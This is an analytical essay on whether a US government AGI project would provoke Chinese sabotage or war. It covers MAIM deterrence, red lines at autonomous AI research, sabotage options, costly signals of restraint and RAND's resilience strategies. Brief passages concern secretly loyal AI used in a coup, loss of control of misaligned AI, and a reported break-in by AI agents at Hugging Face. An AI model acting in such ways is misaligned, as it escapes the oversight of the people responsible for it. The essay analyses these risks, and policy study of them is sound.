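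MAIM didn't create the uncertainty about how close a project is to succeeding, but that uncertainty still makes deterrence less reliable. A government that can't tell how close a project is may attack far too early or not at all, and the project's owner can't predict which. Abecassis also finds the case for inspections circular. A government would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could instead threaten something unrelated to the suspected project, but that would mean blackmailing a nuclear power.

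Hendrycks and Khoja propose that governments monitor each other's AI projects through espionage at first and add inspections later. This could work while security stays lax, but one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for wanting a national project is to keep Chinese spies out. If the project kept them out, China could no longer monitor American AI when it had the most reason to worry.

### Where the red line is

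A government can avoid provoking an attack by advancing in steps each too small to justify a war, which strategists call salami slicing. Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ask which step towards superintelligence would make China act.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at the start of an intelligence recursion, which they define as "fully autonomous AI research and development". This excludes today's AI-assisted research. But if AI did 30% of a laboratory's research one year, 60% the next and 90% the year after, a rival would struggle to say when the research had become fully autonomous. Abecassis expects AI to speed up research smoothly in this way. He also thinks that a line at full automation leaves almost no margin for error, because a recursion might be over before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer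 that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence.

They also argue that a threat can work even if nobody knows exactly what would trigger it. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows how destructive it would have to be, and no country has tested the threat by taking down the US power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would get a plane shot down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nothing would.

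Precise lines have drawbacks too. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that an opponent who knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it. Leaders also dislike promising a fixed response, and in the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out such threats.

MAIM doesn't need an exact line. But in Hendrycks and Khoja's example, both governments would notice a blackout at once, and only the response would be in doubt. With a recursion, the rival might not know whether the forbidden event had happened at all. That uncertainty is much more serious, and dialogue about responses can't remove it.

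Mazarr thinks there may never be a decisive moment for rivals to notice. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and many of its benefits to take years because people must still validate discoveries and manufacture products. If he is right, rivals will have trouble deciding when to attack, but they will also have less reason to do so. He would be wrong if recursive self-improvement turned a small lead into a large one within months, and neither he nor Hendrycks can rule that out on present evidence.

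Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" is too vacuous a threshold to be useful. If Washington announced a national AGI project, a government that followed their advice would therefore wait for evidence of automated research before attacking it, and by then the project might have had years to grow.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor both, but such an early line would delay some of AI's benefits. American companies have probably crossed any such line already, so a rival that adopted it now would have to attack at once or negotiate.

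Hendrycks and Khoja expect that if all other communication fails, the first mild attacks will show the other side that it has crossed a line. That might work, but by then the two countries would be attacking each other's AI projects, which deterrence was supposed to prevent.

### How long the damage would last

If a saboteur ruins a training run, the developers still know how to repeat it. Abecassis notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference early. They can then resume from the last good version. The model's owner may also have copies of the weights at other sites. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move the training elsewhere, and that new methods increasingly let developers spread the computing across several sites.

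Malicious software that damages chips would have trouble reaching all of them, because they may differ in design and belong to several companies. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have, according to Abecassis. Staff could also turn off the power once they noticed the attack. Missiles would have trouble reaching every target too. Mazarr says that neither the US nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

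Abecassis has also watched the US and China sabotage each other's AI projects in tabletop exercises. The sabotage slowed both sides, but spying, cyberattacks and even missile strikes did not stop AI development in any game he had seen. He admits that he has seen only a limited number of games.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since delaying it by some years would give governments time to agree on a more verifiable arrangement. They also point out that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. China is well placed to do this because it could blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, though a blockade could itself easily start a war.

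Some attacks could do more lasting harm. Delaney suggests that China might hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The US might then be afraid to use the model in weapons or military planning, even if engineers found nothing. A more extreme attack would be a nuclear explosion high above the US, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids across much of the country. Delaney thinks a few such explosions could set AI back by years.

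Whether a delay of a few months is worthwhile depends on what the attacker wants. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the US in April 2025. A single delay of that length would have let China catch up. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their article, argues that stealing a model's weights is also a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. But the US could respond by sabotaging Chinese projects. If each side delayed the other by six months, the US would keep its lead and both would have spent a great deal of effort.

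A country considering a bid for dominance may see little reason to stop voluntarily, particularly if it thinks a rival's attack might fail. Rehman and his colleagues, as quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, argue that a government that halts its own AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has wrecked. Abecassis allows an exception for leaders who dislike risk, who might be unwilling to lose a huge investment or start a conflict even if the bid looked worthwhile on average. But Abecassis also thinks fear of coming second could push them to go ahead.

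Sabotage could be worth carrying out even if the threat of it is a poor deterrent. China might gain six valuable months from an attack that Washington had already considered and decided it could survive.

### Whether the attacker could limit retaliation

The US could threaten to punish sabotage so severely that China wouldn't dare try it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the US nuclear posture review of 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous for the attacker. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

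The available weapons make this worse. Delaney notes that the US doesn't seem to have a way of knowing that a strike by China's long-range DF-41 or DF-5B missiles was non-nuclear. An American president who saw them coming would have about half an hour to guess whether they carried conventional explosives meant for a data centre or nuclear warheads meant for a city.

Hendrycks and Khoja think an attacker could justify sabotage as self-defence. The RAND commentary calls threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description fits the bid for dominance better. They expect governments to tolerate sabotage more as they grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This may be a fair moral argument, but China would need the US to accept it, and countries that are attacked seldom agree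 that they were the aggressor.

Their example of the power grid also weakens their argument here. If an imprecise American threat of nuclear retaliation has protected the grid from cyberattack, a similar threat could protect an AGI project, and Washington could make it explicit. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's article calls this "effective hardening" and thinks it plausible, though destabilizing. The threat would be most believable as a deterrent to missile strikes. Mueller expects that China could carry out some subtle or limited attacks with little or no risk of a nuclear response, but neither government is likely to know exactly how far China could go.

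An attacker would therefore look for a way to delay the project seriously without provoking a response it could not survive. The electromagnetic pulse would cause the longest delay, but it would require nuclear explosions above the US. Quiet interference with a training run carries far less risk and, as Hendrycks and Khoja say, can work even if the victim never learns who did it, but it may delay the project by only a few weeks. Repeated cyberattacks, perhaps with help from insiders, look like the most practical compromise. The reader who commented on Delaney's review agrees, and puts the chance of such low-level attacks at about 95% and of direct strikes at 20%.

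Delaney thinks attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if the US and China were already fighting over Taiwan. China would already have accepted much of the danger that restrains it in peacetime.

### Racing, hiding and hardening

A threat of attack can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. If China would need six months to recognize recursive self-improvement in an American project and prepare a strike, the project's director has a strong reason to finish in five. Mazarr notes that whichever side reached superintelligence first might be able to block the other's attack, so speed would offer protection. The director would also have reason to hide the project's progress.

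Wildeford and Delaney describe defying such threats as a real option for Washington. The US could promise massive retaliation, strengthen its data centres and make it hard for China to judge when or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without good coordination. They also expect domestic politics to matter, since a president who slowed American AI after a Chinese threat would look weak, even if slowing down was wise.

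Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection takes money and time that would otherwise go into research, so even a threat that doesn't stop a project may slow it. This is probably true of underground data centres but may not stay true of cybersecurity. The reader who commented on Delaney's review suggests that AI programmers could eventually check a project's entire software for flaws and replace the human employees whom a foreign agency might recruit. Mueller thinks defence has a different weakness, since an attacker can ignore whatever is well protected and attack something else, such as the power supply.

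Successful protection against hackers could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles would be left to deter them, which it calls "a dangerously unstable situation". China would then have to choose between a major act of war and doing nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja also think that protecting data centres would reveal a government's intentions. If a government refused to negotiate or allow inspections, suffered some milder attacks, and then hardened its data centres, they think its rivals would have ample confirmation that it was belligerent and could justifiably consider "sober next steps". But a government will want to protect its data centres after an attack, whatever it intends. Iran's drone strikes in the Gulf have given data centre owners a reason to do so even without a threat from a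 superpower.

The 2026 proposals from RAND conflict most directly with MAIM over how vulnerable AI projects should be. Frelinger and Mueller want a more resilient American AI industry, and Mazarr's alternative to MAIM centres on resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest projects to remain vulnerable. If Washington followed RAND's advice while Beijing believed in MAIM, an American programme to prevent war could look to China like preparation for a bid for dominance.

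Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected the response they describe. But a state would expect that response only if it believed the threats, and a government that had hidden and protected its project could dismiss them more easily.

### An unreliable threat can be worse than none

These objections make MAIM look like a poor basis for stability, but they don't show that a national project would be safe from attack. Some make an attack less likely, because China might never notice the danger or might fear American retaliation too much to act. Others only make an attack harder to predict. False alarms and unclear red lines could lead to attacks that neither side had planned, and a rival close behind might be tempted to attack even if that delayed the project by only six months.

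The risk of a clash depends on whether Washington starts the project and whether China then attacks it. A completely reliable threat of sabotage would prevent a clash by deterring Washington from starting. If nobody took the threat seriously and China had no intention of carrying it out, Washington would start the project and China would not attack. The danger comes from threats between these extremes, which Washington may doubt enough to go ahead but China may still carry out.

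Suppose Washington would give up the project if it thought the chance of a serious attack was above 50%. At 60%, it gives up the project, so there is nothing to attack. If doubts about sabotage bring the chance down to 40%, Washington goes ahead, and the risk of an attack rises from zero to 40%. The project becomes reasonably safe only when the chance falls much further, say to 5%.

The two governments may also disagree about the chance of an attack. American officials might read the critics of MAIM, conclude that China is probably bluffing and put the chance at 20%, when Chinese leaders are 60% likely to order an attack. The United States would then start a project it would have abandoned if it had understood China better. Wildeford and Delaney think such a mistake is possible, and Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action.

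Delaney's estimates give a rough idea of the size of this risk. He puts the chance that China would act effectively against American AI at 42%, and the chance that the US would then back down at 60%. That leaves about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the US refuses to yield. Some of those cases might involve nothing worse than years of mutual hacking, but they also include the wars that MAIM is meant to prevent. The two estimates aren't fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the US to fight back.

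Hendrycks and Khoja go too far in the other direction when they write that escalation is "unavoidable" if states are rational and take no cooperative measures. Nuclear powers have put up with many frightening developments in each other's arsenals without attacking, and Delaney's estimates imply a 58% chance that China wouldn't mount an effective attack on American AI. But the critics don't answer Hendrycks and Khoja's more specific point that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

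## Whether a government project is more provocative than competing companies

Opponents of a national AGI project have to compare it with private development, because US companies would go on building AGI without one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites statements of this aim by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including Mark Zuckerberg's *Personal Superintelligence*. If China has tolerated this so far, opponents need to explain why government control would be more provocative.

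### What government control would add

Companies sell AI to almost anyone who will pay, so a rival has an innocent explanation for their data centres. Barnett and Scher think private development looks like business as usual to China, because Washington gives no "overt signals that it intends to disempower China". In their scenario, China then feels no need to race or to sabotage American AI. But they list as open questions whether China would sabotage companies anyway, and whether states have done so before. Iranian drones have since struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, though during a war.

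American policy towards China suggests what happens when this innocent explanation stops being believable. In *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, an Oxford master's thesis, Kot (2025) argues that a government judges a foreign technology partly by who controls the companies that make it. The more those companies serve the state, and the more closely civilian and military industry work together, the harder it is for outsiders to tell peaceful uses from military ones.

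From the 1990s, the US let China buy technology for civilian use but refused exports that would directly and significantly help its military. Xi Jinping then tied Chinese companies more closely to national security, and American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones. In October 2022 they restricted exports of advanced chips to all of China. One industry expert told the *New York Times* that five years earlier he would have called such rules an act of war.

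If Chinese officials reason the same way, a national project would also make them more suspicious of American companies that stayed out of it. Kot warns that a theory built on one case may not apply elsewhere. Washington responded with trade restrictions, so the case supports the fear of economic retaliation much better than the fear of bombing.

A national project would also put AGI under the same president who commands the armed forces. If a company built AGI, the government would first have to buy it or legally compel the company to hand it over. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that a company can delay this somewhat, but the delay might do little to reassure a rival that expected the government to get the technology either way.

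A declaration could still change what a rival believes about American intentions. Suppose China sees a 30% chance that Washington wants to dominate it with AI. It thinks a government with that aim would start a national project 60% of the time, and a government without it 15% of the time. Once Washington announces a project, China should raise its estimate to

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.15) ≈ 0.63

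If Washington leaves AGI to companies, the same reasoning lowers China's estimate from 30% to about 17%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the claim about provocation holds only if a government that wants dominance is much more likely to start a project than one that doesn't.

### How the Chinese military read AlphaGo

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat one of the world's best players. It came from DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, and had no military purpose. *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Wenquan Xiao's 2025 dissertation at Columbia University, studied how the Chinese military reacted.

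Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and applied the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without an event by combining comparison cases that followed a similar path before it. Xiao found that AlphaGo led the Chinese military to publish significantly more about AI, and calls the program's release a "Sputnik moment" for China. Xiao also found that military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American AI power. Patell and Guest quote the dissertation's conclusion that these researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities".

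This weakens the claim that private ownership reassures China. If Chinese military researchers saw American power in a board-game program from London, they are unlikely to see only commerce in a company that says it is building superintelligence. However, Xiao didn't compare AlphaGo with a similar success by a government, and a government success might have alarmed them more. China's reaction was also mild. It did more work on AI, much as the US responded to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 by building up its own space programme rather than attacking the Soviet launch site.

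Chinese officials may also assume that American companies work with their government the way Chinese ones do, and so doubt that a company like Google is independent of Washington. Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, describes a system in which the Chinese state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put breakthroughs to use at scale. Privately owned Chinese companies also do military work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 338 organizations with AI-related military contracts and found that close to three-quarters reported no state ownership.

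The official would be partly right. Patell and Guest point out that the US government can buy strategically important AI from companies that remain independent, since contractors already make most of its weapons. They add that the government may become more closely involved with AI companies later, and that rivals may believe the two are closely linked even where few links exist. Lu Chuanying made this kind of mistake when he treated Stargate, a private venture, as part of a federal strategy.

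All this reduces what China could learn from a declaration. In the example, suppose China thinks a government that wanted dominance could get most of what it needed from companies, and would therefore start a national project only 30% of the time. A project then raises China's estimate of the chance that the government wants dominance to 46% instead of 63%. Leaving AGI to companies lowers the estimate only to 26%, so private development reassures China much less than before.

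### Who could stop the work

China may also fear that Americans will lose control of their AI, and several companies could pose a greater risk of this than one project. Suppose five companies each have a 5% risk of losing control. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control is about 23%, so a single project with twice the risk of each company, 10%, would still be safer than all five together. But the companies use similar methods, so they might all succeed or fail together. The combined risk would then be close to 5%, and the project would be more dangerous. In the *Intelligence Rising* games, China sometimes attacked because American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety.

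A government could also stop the work more easily if there were only one project. Barnett and Scher oppose a national project, but they grant that it would centralize the ability to impose safeguards and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They also note that slowing or halting American AI might be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate, and that the project could switch to designing the technology needed to enforce a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project work from the start on ways to verify international limits on AI.

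Washington can still negotiate about laboratories it doesn't own. It can sign a treaty that binds private companies and send inspectors to their data centres, as it does with chemical plants. Barnett and Scher describe an agreement under which the US and China monitor each other's AI work as one possible outcome of private development. A government project would mainly save time in an emergency, because the president could order his own staff to stop, whereas a company might challenge the order in court.

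Whether he would give that order is less certain. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, warns that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead. Barnett and Scher point out that the people in charge might have to give up power if the project changed course, which would give them a personal reason to continue. China would have to judge whether the Americans would use their ability to stop, and it would have little reason to hope so if they had advertised the project as a race.

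### The espionage dilemma

Aschenbrenner wants a national project partly because it would have better security. But Katzke and Futerman see a dilemma, because if spies can steal a project's work, it loses its lead, and if they can't, rivals have more reason to attack it.

Today's companies are on the weak-security side of this dilemma. Barnett and Scher expect that without government help, states would steal the leading companies' models. A RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that without such help, preventing theft by determined states may be impossible. By preventing this theft, a government project would protect the American lead and take away China's easiest way of keeping up.

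The dilemma is less stark if security is imperfect. In the earlier worked example, the rival put the chance that a national project would bring American dominance at 0.49, just above the 0.46 at which a missile strike became better than waiting. Suppose the rival also has a chance t of stealing enough to keep up, which the example left out. The chance of dominance then falls to

0.49 × (1 − t)

A missile strike is better than waiting only while t is below about 6%. If the chance of dominance had started at 0.7, the threshold would be about 34%. Covert sabotage does less harm to the attacker, so in the first case it remains better than waiting until t is around 60%. A moderately leaky project might therefore avoid a missile strike but still be sabotaged. Its expected lead would also shrink as t rose, so the US would gain safety from attack by giving up some of the advantage it had started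 the project to gain.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that the US could achieve perfect security anyway. The project could disconnect its computers from outside networks and watch its staff closely, but this would be expensive and might drive away the best researchers. Employees could still make mistakes, take bribes or give in to blackmail. Some might change their minds about superintelligence after joining and decide that outsiders should be told about the work.

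Companies would face the same dilemma if they were equally secure and equally far ahead. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the US government couldn't protect several companies, by helping them directly or imposing strict standards. China would then lose access to American research even without an announced government project. The provocation in that case would be the secure American lead, regardless of who owned the computers.

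Katzke and Futerman expect tight security to lead a national project to gather its work in one place, where a single attack could hit all of it. If so, the project would still differ from competing companies. A government could instead spread the project over several sites, but each additional site would need its own guards and vetted staff.

### Forethought's verdict on a single project

Davidson and Hadshar compare one Western AGI project with several in a note for Forethought, a research organization that studies how the world might manage the arrival of advanced AI. They find it "very unclear" which would be better, but tentatively guess that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power rather than because it would provoke an attack.

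A single project would have no Western competitors to race against, though teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could restrain racing between several companies. Competition has some safety benefits, since companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the US pooled its computing power, it might build AGI sooner and get further ahead, which could give it room to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But bureaucracy might slow the project, and China might respond by combining its own efforts, perhaps more efficiently than the US. Forethought notes that China might also try to hold the US back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that the race would intensify, because China would speed up and try harder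 to steal American models, though they say they could be wrong if China lacks the computing power to compete.

Forethought also sees arguments both ways on security. A single project would have more money for protection and fewer separate systems to defend, but it might attract more serious attacks, and earlier ones. If it grew larger than all the companies it replaced combined, it could also have more buildings and employees for spies to target. Forethought thinks centralization would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has great resources and would then have a stronger motive to steal.

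Davidson and Hadshar's deciding concern is power inside the US. A project without competitors would have little reason to sell its best AI, and few outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would be easier for someone to make the AI secretly loyal to a small group, which might then use it in a coup. Congress could require the project to share its models and accept checks on its power, but Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop such a powerful project from ignoring those rules. Katzke and Futerman have the same worry, because an AI that could overpower foreign armies could also help whoever controlled it overpower the rest of the US.

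This ranking depends on how likely AI is to escape control. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others in the field do, and accepts that a higher risk could outweigh the danger of concentrated power. Barnett and Scher, who consider loss of control the default outcome, also doubt that private development would spread power much. They expect it to produce massive economic inequality and think a company or another group could still use AI to seize control.

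### Where safety researchers part company

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, and his co-authors give the most weight to the fear of provocation. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high extreme on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and they place Burdette and his colleagues at RAND at the low extreme. Katzke and Futerman are closer to Hendrycks, since they treat war between great powers as the first barrier to winning a race. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also see the risk of war as a reason against a government project, but they call private development reckless too.

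Forethought gives provocation less weight, and discusses it mostly as something that would make China race harder and steal more. Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, bases his argument on loss of control instead. Patell, of the research organization GovAI, and Guest, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, fall in between. They find it "not at all clear" that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but think a government that feared one might still risk war to prevent it.

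The main disagreement is about how much power superintelligence would give its first owner, and how soon. Hendrycks and Katzke start from the possibility that one state could quickly gain power over all the others, which would give China a reason to take extreme risks. Forethought thinks governments could make such an advantage very unlikely, for example by requiring the leading developer to sell its competitors models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. If that worked, a government project would be a strong competitor to China but not a threat to its survival.

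China would be most likely to attack an American AGI project if it believed that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world within months. That belief would also make the project's ownership matter less, because Washington could take over a company's superintelligence as soon as it was finished. The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja propose, fully autonomous AI research, would apply to a company as much as to a government. A declared government project would therefore make the most difference early on, while China was still unsure how powerful AI would become and what Washington wanted from it. The project might then set off a race or a campaign of sabotage that China would otherwise have put off. Once an American company was visibly close to superintelligence, private ownership would protect it much less, and Barnett and Scher doubt that Washington would have left it alone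 for that long.

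## Ways to make a project less threatening to rivals

Washington couldn't remove every reason for China to fear an American AGI project. A successful project would make the US much stronger, no matter who ran it or what they had promised. But China would also respond to how it expected the US to use that strength, and Washington has some influence over those expectations. The researchers and computers that Aschenbrenner wants for his nonproliferation regime could instead operate under a law against using their AI to attack first, or under an agreement with China to stop at a certain point.

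Patell and Guest examine a strategy they call restraint, in which the US would show its rivals that it wouldn't threaten their survival even if its AI made that easy. The US wouldn't have to slow down or give up its lead. They argue only that restraint deserves comparison with other ways to avoid a war over AI, not that it is the best one. They answer the objection that restraint is a favour to Beijing by arguing that a war with a near-equal would badly harm the US even if it won. They add that during the Cold War the US sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the standoff with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

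### Making a promise believable

If a president privately assures Xi Jinping of his good intentions, Xi has little reason to believe him, because a president who planned to dominate China would say the same thing. Political scientists therefore study costly signals, in which a leader loses something by making a promise or by breaking it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds and find serious problems with each.

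A government ties its hands when it makes a promise that would be damaging to break. The president might publicly vow to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would lose credibility at home and abroad if he broke his word. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive government only if the damage is at least as large as its gain from dominance. Lost credibility may well do less damage than that, because American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the US benefits, and a country that dominates the world has less need of other countries' trust.

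Sunk costs are costs that a government pays now, whatever it does later. Mobilizing troops in a crisis is partly a sunk cost, since the money is gone even if no war follows. The US could similarly try to reassure China by spending heavily on research into making AI models obey rules about sovereignty. But an aggressive government has even more reason to pay than a restrained one. If dominance is worth 100 to an aggressive government and nothing extra to a restrained one, and a preventive war would leave either of them worse off by 30, the restrained government would pay up to 30 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 130, because the war would also deny it dominance. China would learn nothing from the payment, because an aggressive government would make any payment that a restrained one would.

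Installment costs come due later but, like sunk costs, are owed whatever the government does. The standard example is the upkeep of a military base on an ally's territory. Installment costs fail to demonstrate restraint for the same reason sunk costs do.

A reducible cost is one that a government pays up front and partly recovers if it keeps its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the US could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over. American developers would keep using the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the US attacked a rival. This would give the US a material reason not to attack, one that doesn't depend on voters or reputation. The stake would have to be enormous, though, and a country with powerful AI might be able to replace the chips easily or take them back by force. Patell and Guest also consider using prized historical artefacts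 as the deposit, since AI couldn't make more of them.

### Making domination impossible

A foreclosure guarantee would remove a country's option of dominating its rivals, so nobody would have to rely on fear of the consequences to keep that country from breaking a promise. For example, the US could train all its advanced AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, even if the president asked. If China were sure this worked, it would have nothing to fear from the systems themselves.

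Nobody can yet train an AI to refuse that reliably, and anyone who has the model weights can cheaply undo such training. The AI might also contribute to an innocent-looking discovery that people then turn into a weapon, or help build a successor without the restriction. Developers could try to make each generation of AI pass the restriction on to the next, but they would then be less able to correct a system whose goals turned out wrong. So a guarantee strong enough to reassure China might increase the risk of losing control of the AI.

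After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon would probably also object to a sovereignty guarantee, because it would have to rely on AI that could refuse a direct order from its commanders.

Weapons could carry simpler limits. Patell and Guest describe a Minuteman III, an American nuclear missile, that would disable itself on entering a particular country's airspace. This limit only requires the missile to track its own location. A missile that could fire only in response to an attack would need a way to establish that an attack had happened, and both sides would have reason to falsify the evidence. Either kind of limit would reassure China only if it covered most of the American arsenal and China could check that nobody had removed it.

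### Why promises weaken

The success of an AGI project would undermine many of these commitments. A deposit of $500 billion looks like a serious commitment today, but it might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had made several times larger. How the US behaves while other countries can resist it is also weak evidence of how it would behave once they couldn't. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

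The people who make a promise may also change their minds or leave office. A project that began under one president could easily finish under another, and China might expect any president to become more aggressive as dominance came within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive is no higher than

cost of war / harm from domination

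If war would be a quarter as bad for the rival as domination, it can tolerate up to a 25% chance of domination rather than attack. That isn't much when an American election may come before the promise has to be kept. The model also assumes that an attack would certainly stop the project, so a rival that doubted this would tolerate a higher chance.

Congress could make a change of president matter less. In 2025 the Trump administration took the position that it didn't need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites. A law that required the president to consult Congress before any first strike would at least give Congress a formal opportunity to object. The law would need careful wording to cover attacks by autonomous weapons, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. An earlier war powers bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and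 lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week.

Patell and Guest also recommend closing gaps in the oversight of covert action and of the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes. They admit that such reforms could backfire, because China might infer from a new rule for AI-derived weapons that the US expected to have some soon.

### How much reassurance is enough

Even together, these measures probably wouldn't satisfy a rival that was certain that the US would gain a decisive strategic advantage and that the US wanted to use it. Real rivals are less certain. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the US is on course to get it, or that the US would use it to destroy them. Patell and Guest argue that a modest increase in trust could keep such a rival from risking war. A promise also doesn't need to last forever if the rival expects to catch up within a few years.

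The earlier strike calculation supports these measures, at least for open attacks. If the rival expected to keep half of its present position under American dominance, rather than a tenth, a missile strike would become better than waiting only once the chance of dominance passed 83%, up from 46%. For covert sabotage the threshold would rise only from 19% to 33%, because the attacker loses so little by it. A rival that put the chance of dominance at 49%, as in the example of a declared national project, would then prefer waiting to a missile strike but would still prefer sabotage to waiting.

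Restraint could therefore make the worst outcome much less likely, but rivals might still interfere with the project in lesser ways. This is a good reason to pair restraint with protection against sabotage.

### RAND's two strategies of resilience

Nuclear strategists speak of "riding out" an attack, which means absorbing it and keeping enough weapons to retaliate. Frelinger and Mueller borrow the idea for their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the US to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways of countering AI-enabled weapons as rivals improve them. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards. It doesn't try to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

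This strategy would weaken the case for a crash project, which depends largely on the belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Frelinger and Mueller regard that belief as dangerous in itself. A government that thought it could survive a Chinese breakthrough would have less reason to gamble on reaching AGI first, or to bomb Chinese laboratories. The strategy does less to reassure China, which gains nothing directly from a more resilient American AI industry.

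Mazarr goes further towards reassuring Beijing. Under his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the US and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the US would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate anyone. The US would also watch AI progress in China closely, keep investing so that it didn't fall far behind, and prepare the whole of society for attacks and accidents involving AI. Those preparations include hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, protecting power and water supplies, and practising how to operate when systems fail. Mazarr admits that the US and China trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and treats the promises as a base for later measures.

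Mazarr's plan fits his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He expects a growing series of separate dangers, such as engineered pathogens or AI systems that cause harm on their own, which neither country could solve by bombing the other. In February 2026 he thought the first such events might come within months. That July, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If he is wrong about gradual progress, his plan would do little for a country that suddenly finds itself about to lose everything. The plan's instruction to keep up in AI could also turn into a race if both governments defined "falling behind" broadly.

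### Two views of the race

The race would continue under both restraint and resilience. Katzke and Futerman instead want the US and China to agree not to build superintelligence, and they think both countries would have good reason to keep such an agreement.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the AGI race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt, in which each side races only because it expects the other to. Once both are holding back, neither gains by changing course. Many people instead assume that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had held back. An agreement would then be hard to sustain, because each side would gain by cheating.

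The payoff table in the December 2024 version of their paper shows a different game. If the first number in each cell belongs to the player who chooses the row, as is conventional, a country's payoffs are those in the third column below. The last column swaps two of them to produce the game the text describes.

| The country | Its rival | Payoff as printed | Payoff in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
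| Holds back | Holds back | 10 | 10 |
| Holds back | Races | 2 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 0 | 2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 |

With the printed numbers, each country does better by holding back whatever its rival does (10 against 0, or 2 against 1), so neither would need to trust the other. The numbers seem to be in the wrong order, and correcting them does not change the argument in the text.

In the corrected game, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point without the arithmetic, saying that verification need not be close to perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. But the threshold also depends on how bad it is to be the only one holding back. If that outcome is worth −50 instead of 0, a country needs to be about 86% sure that its rival will hold back. The higher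 threshold may be closer to how governments think, since Katzke and Futerman count being at an enemy's mercy among the worst things that can happen to a state.

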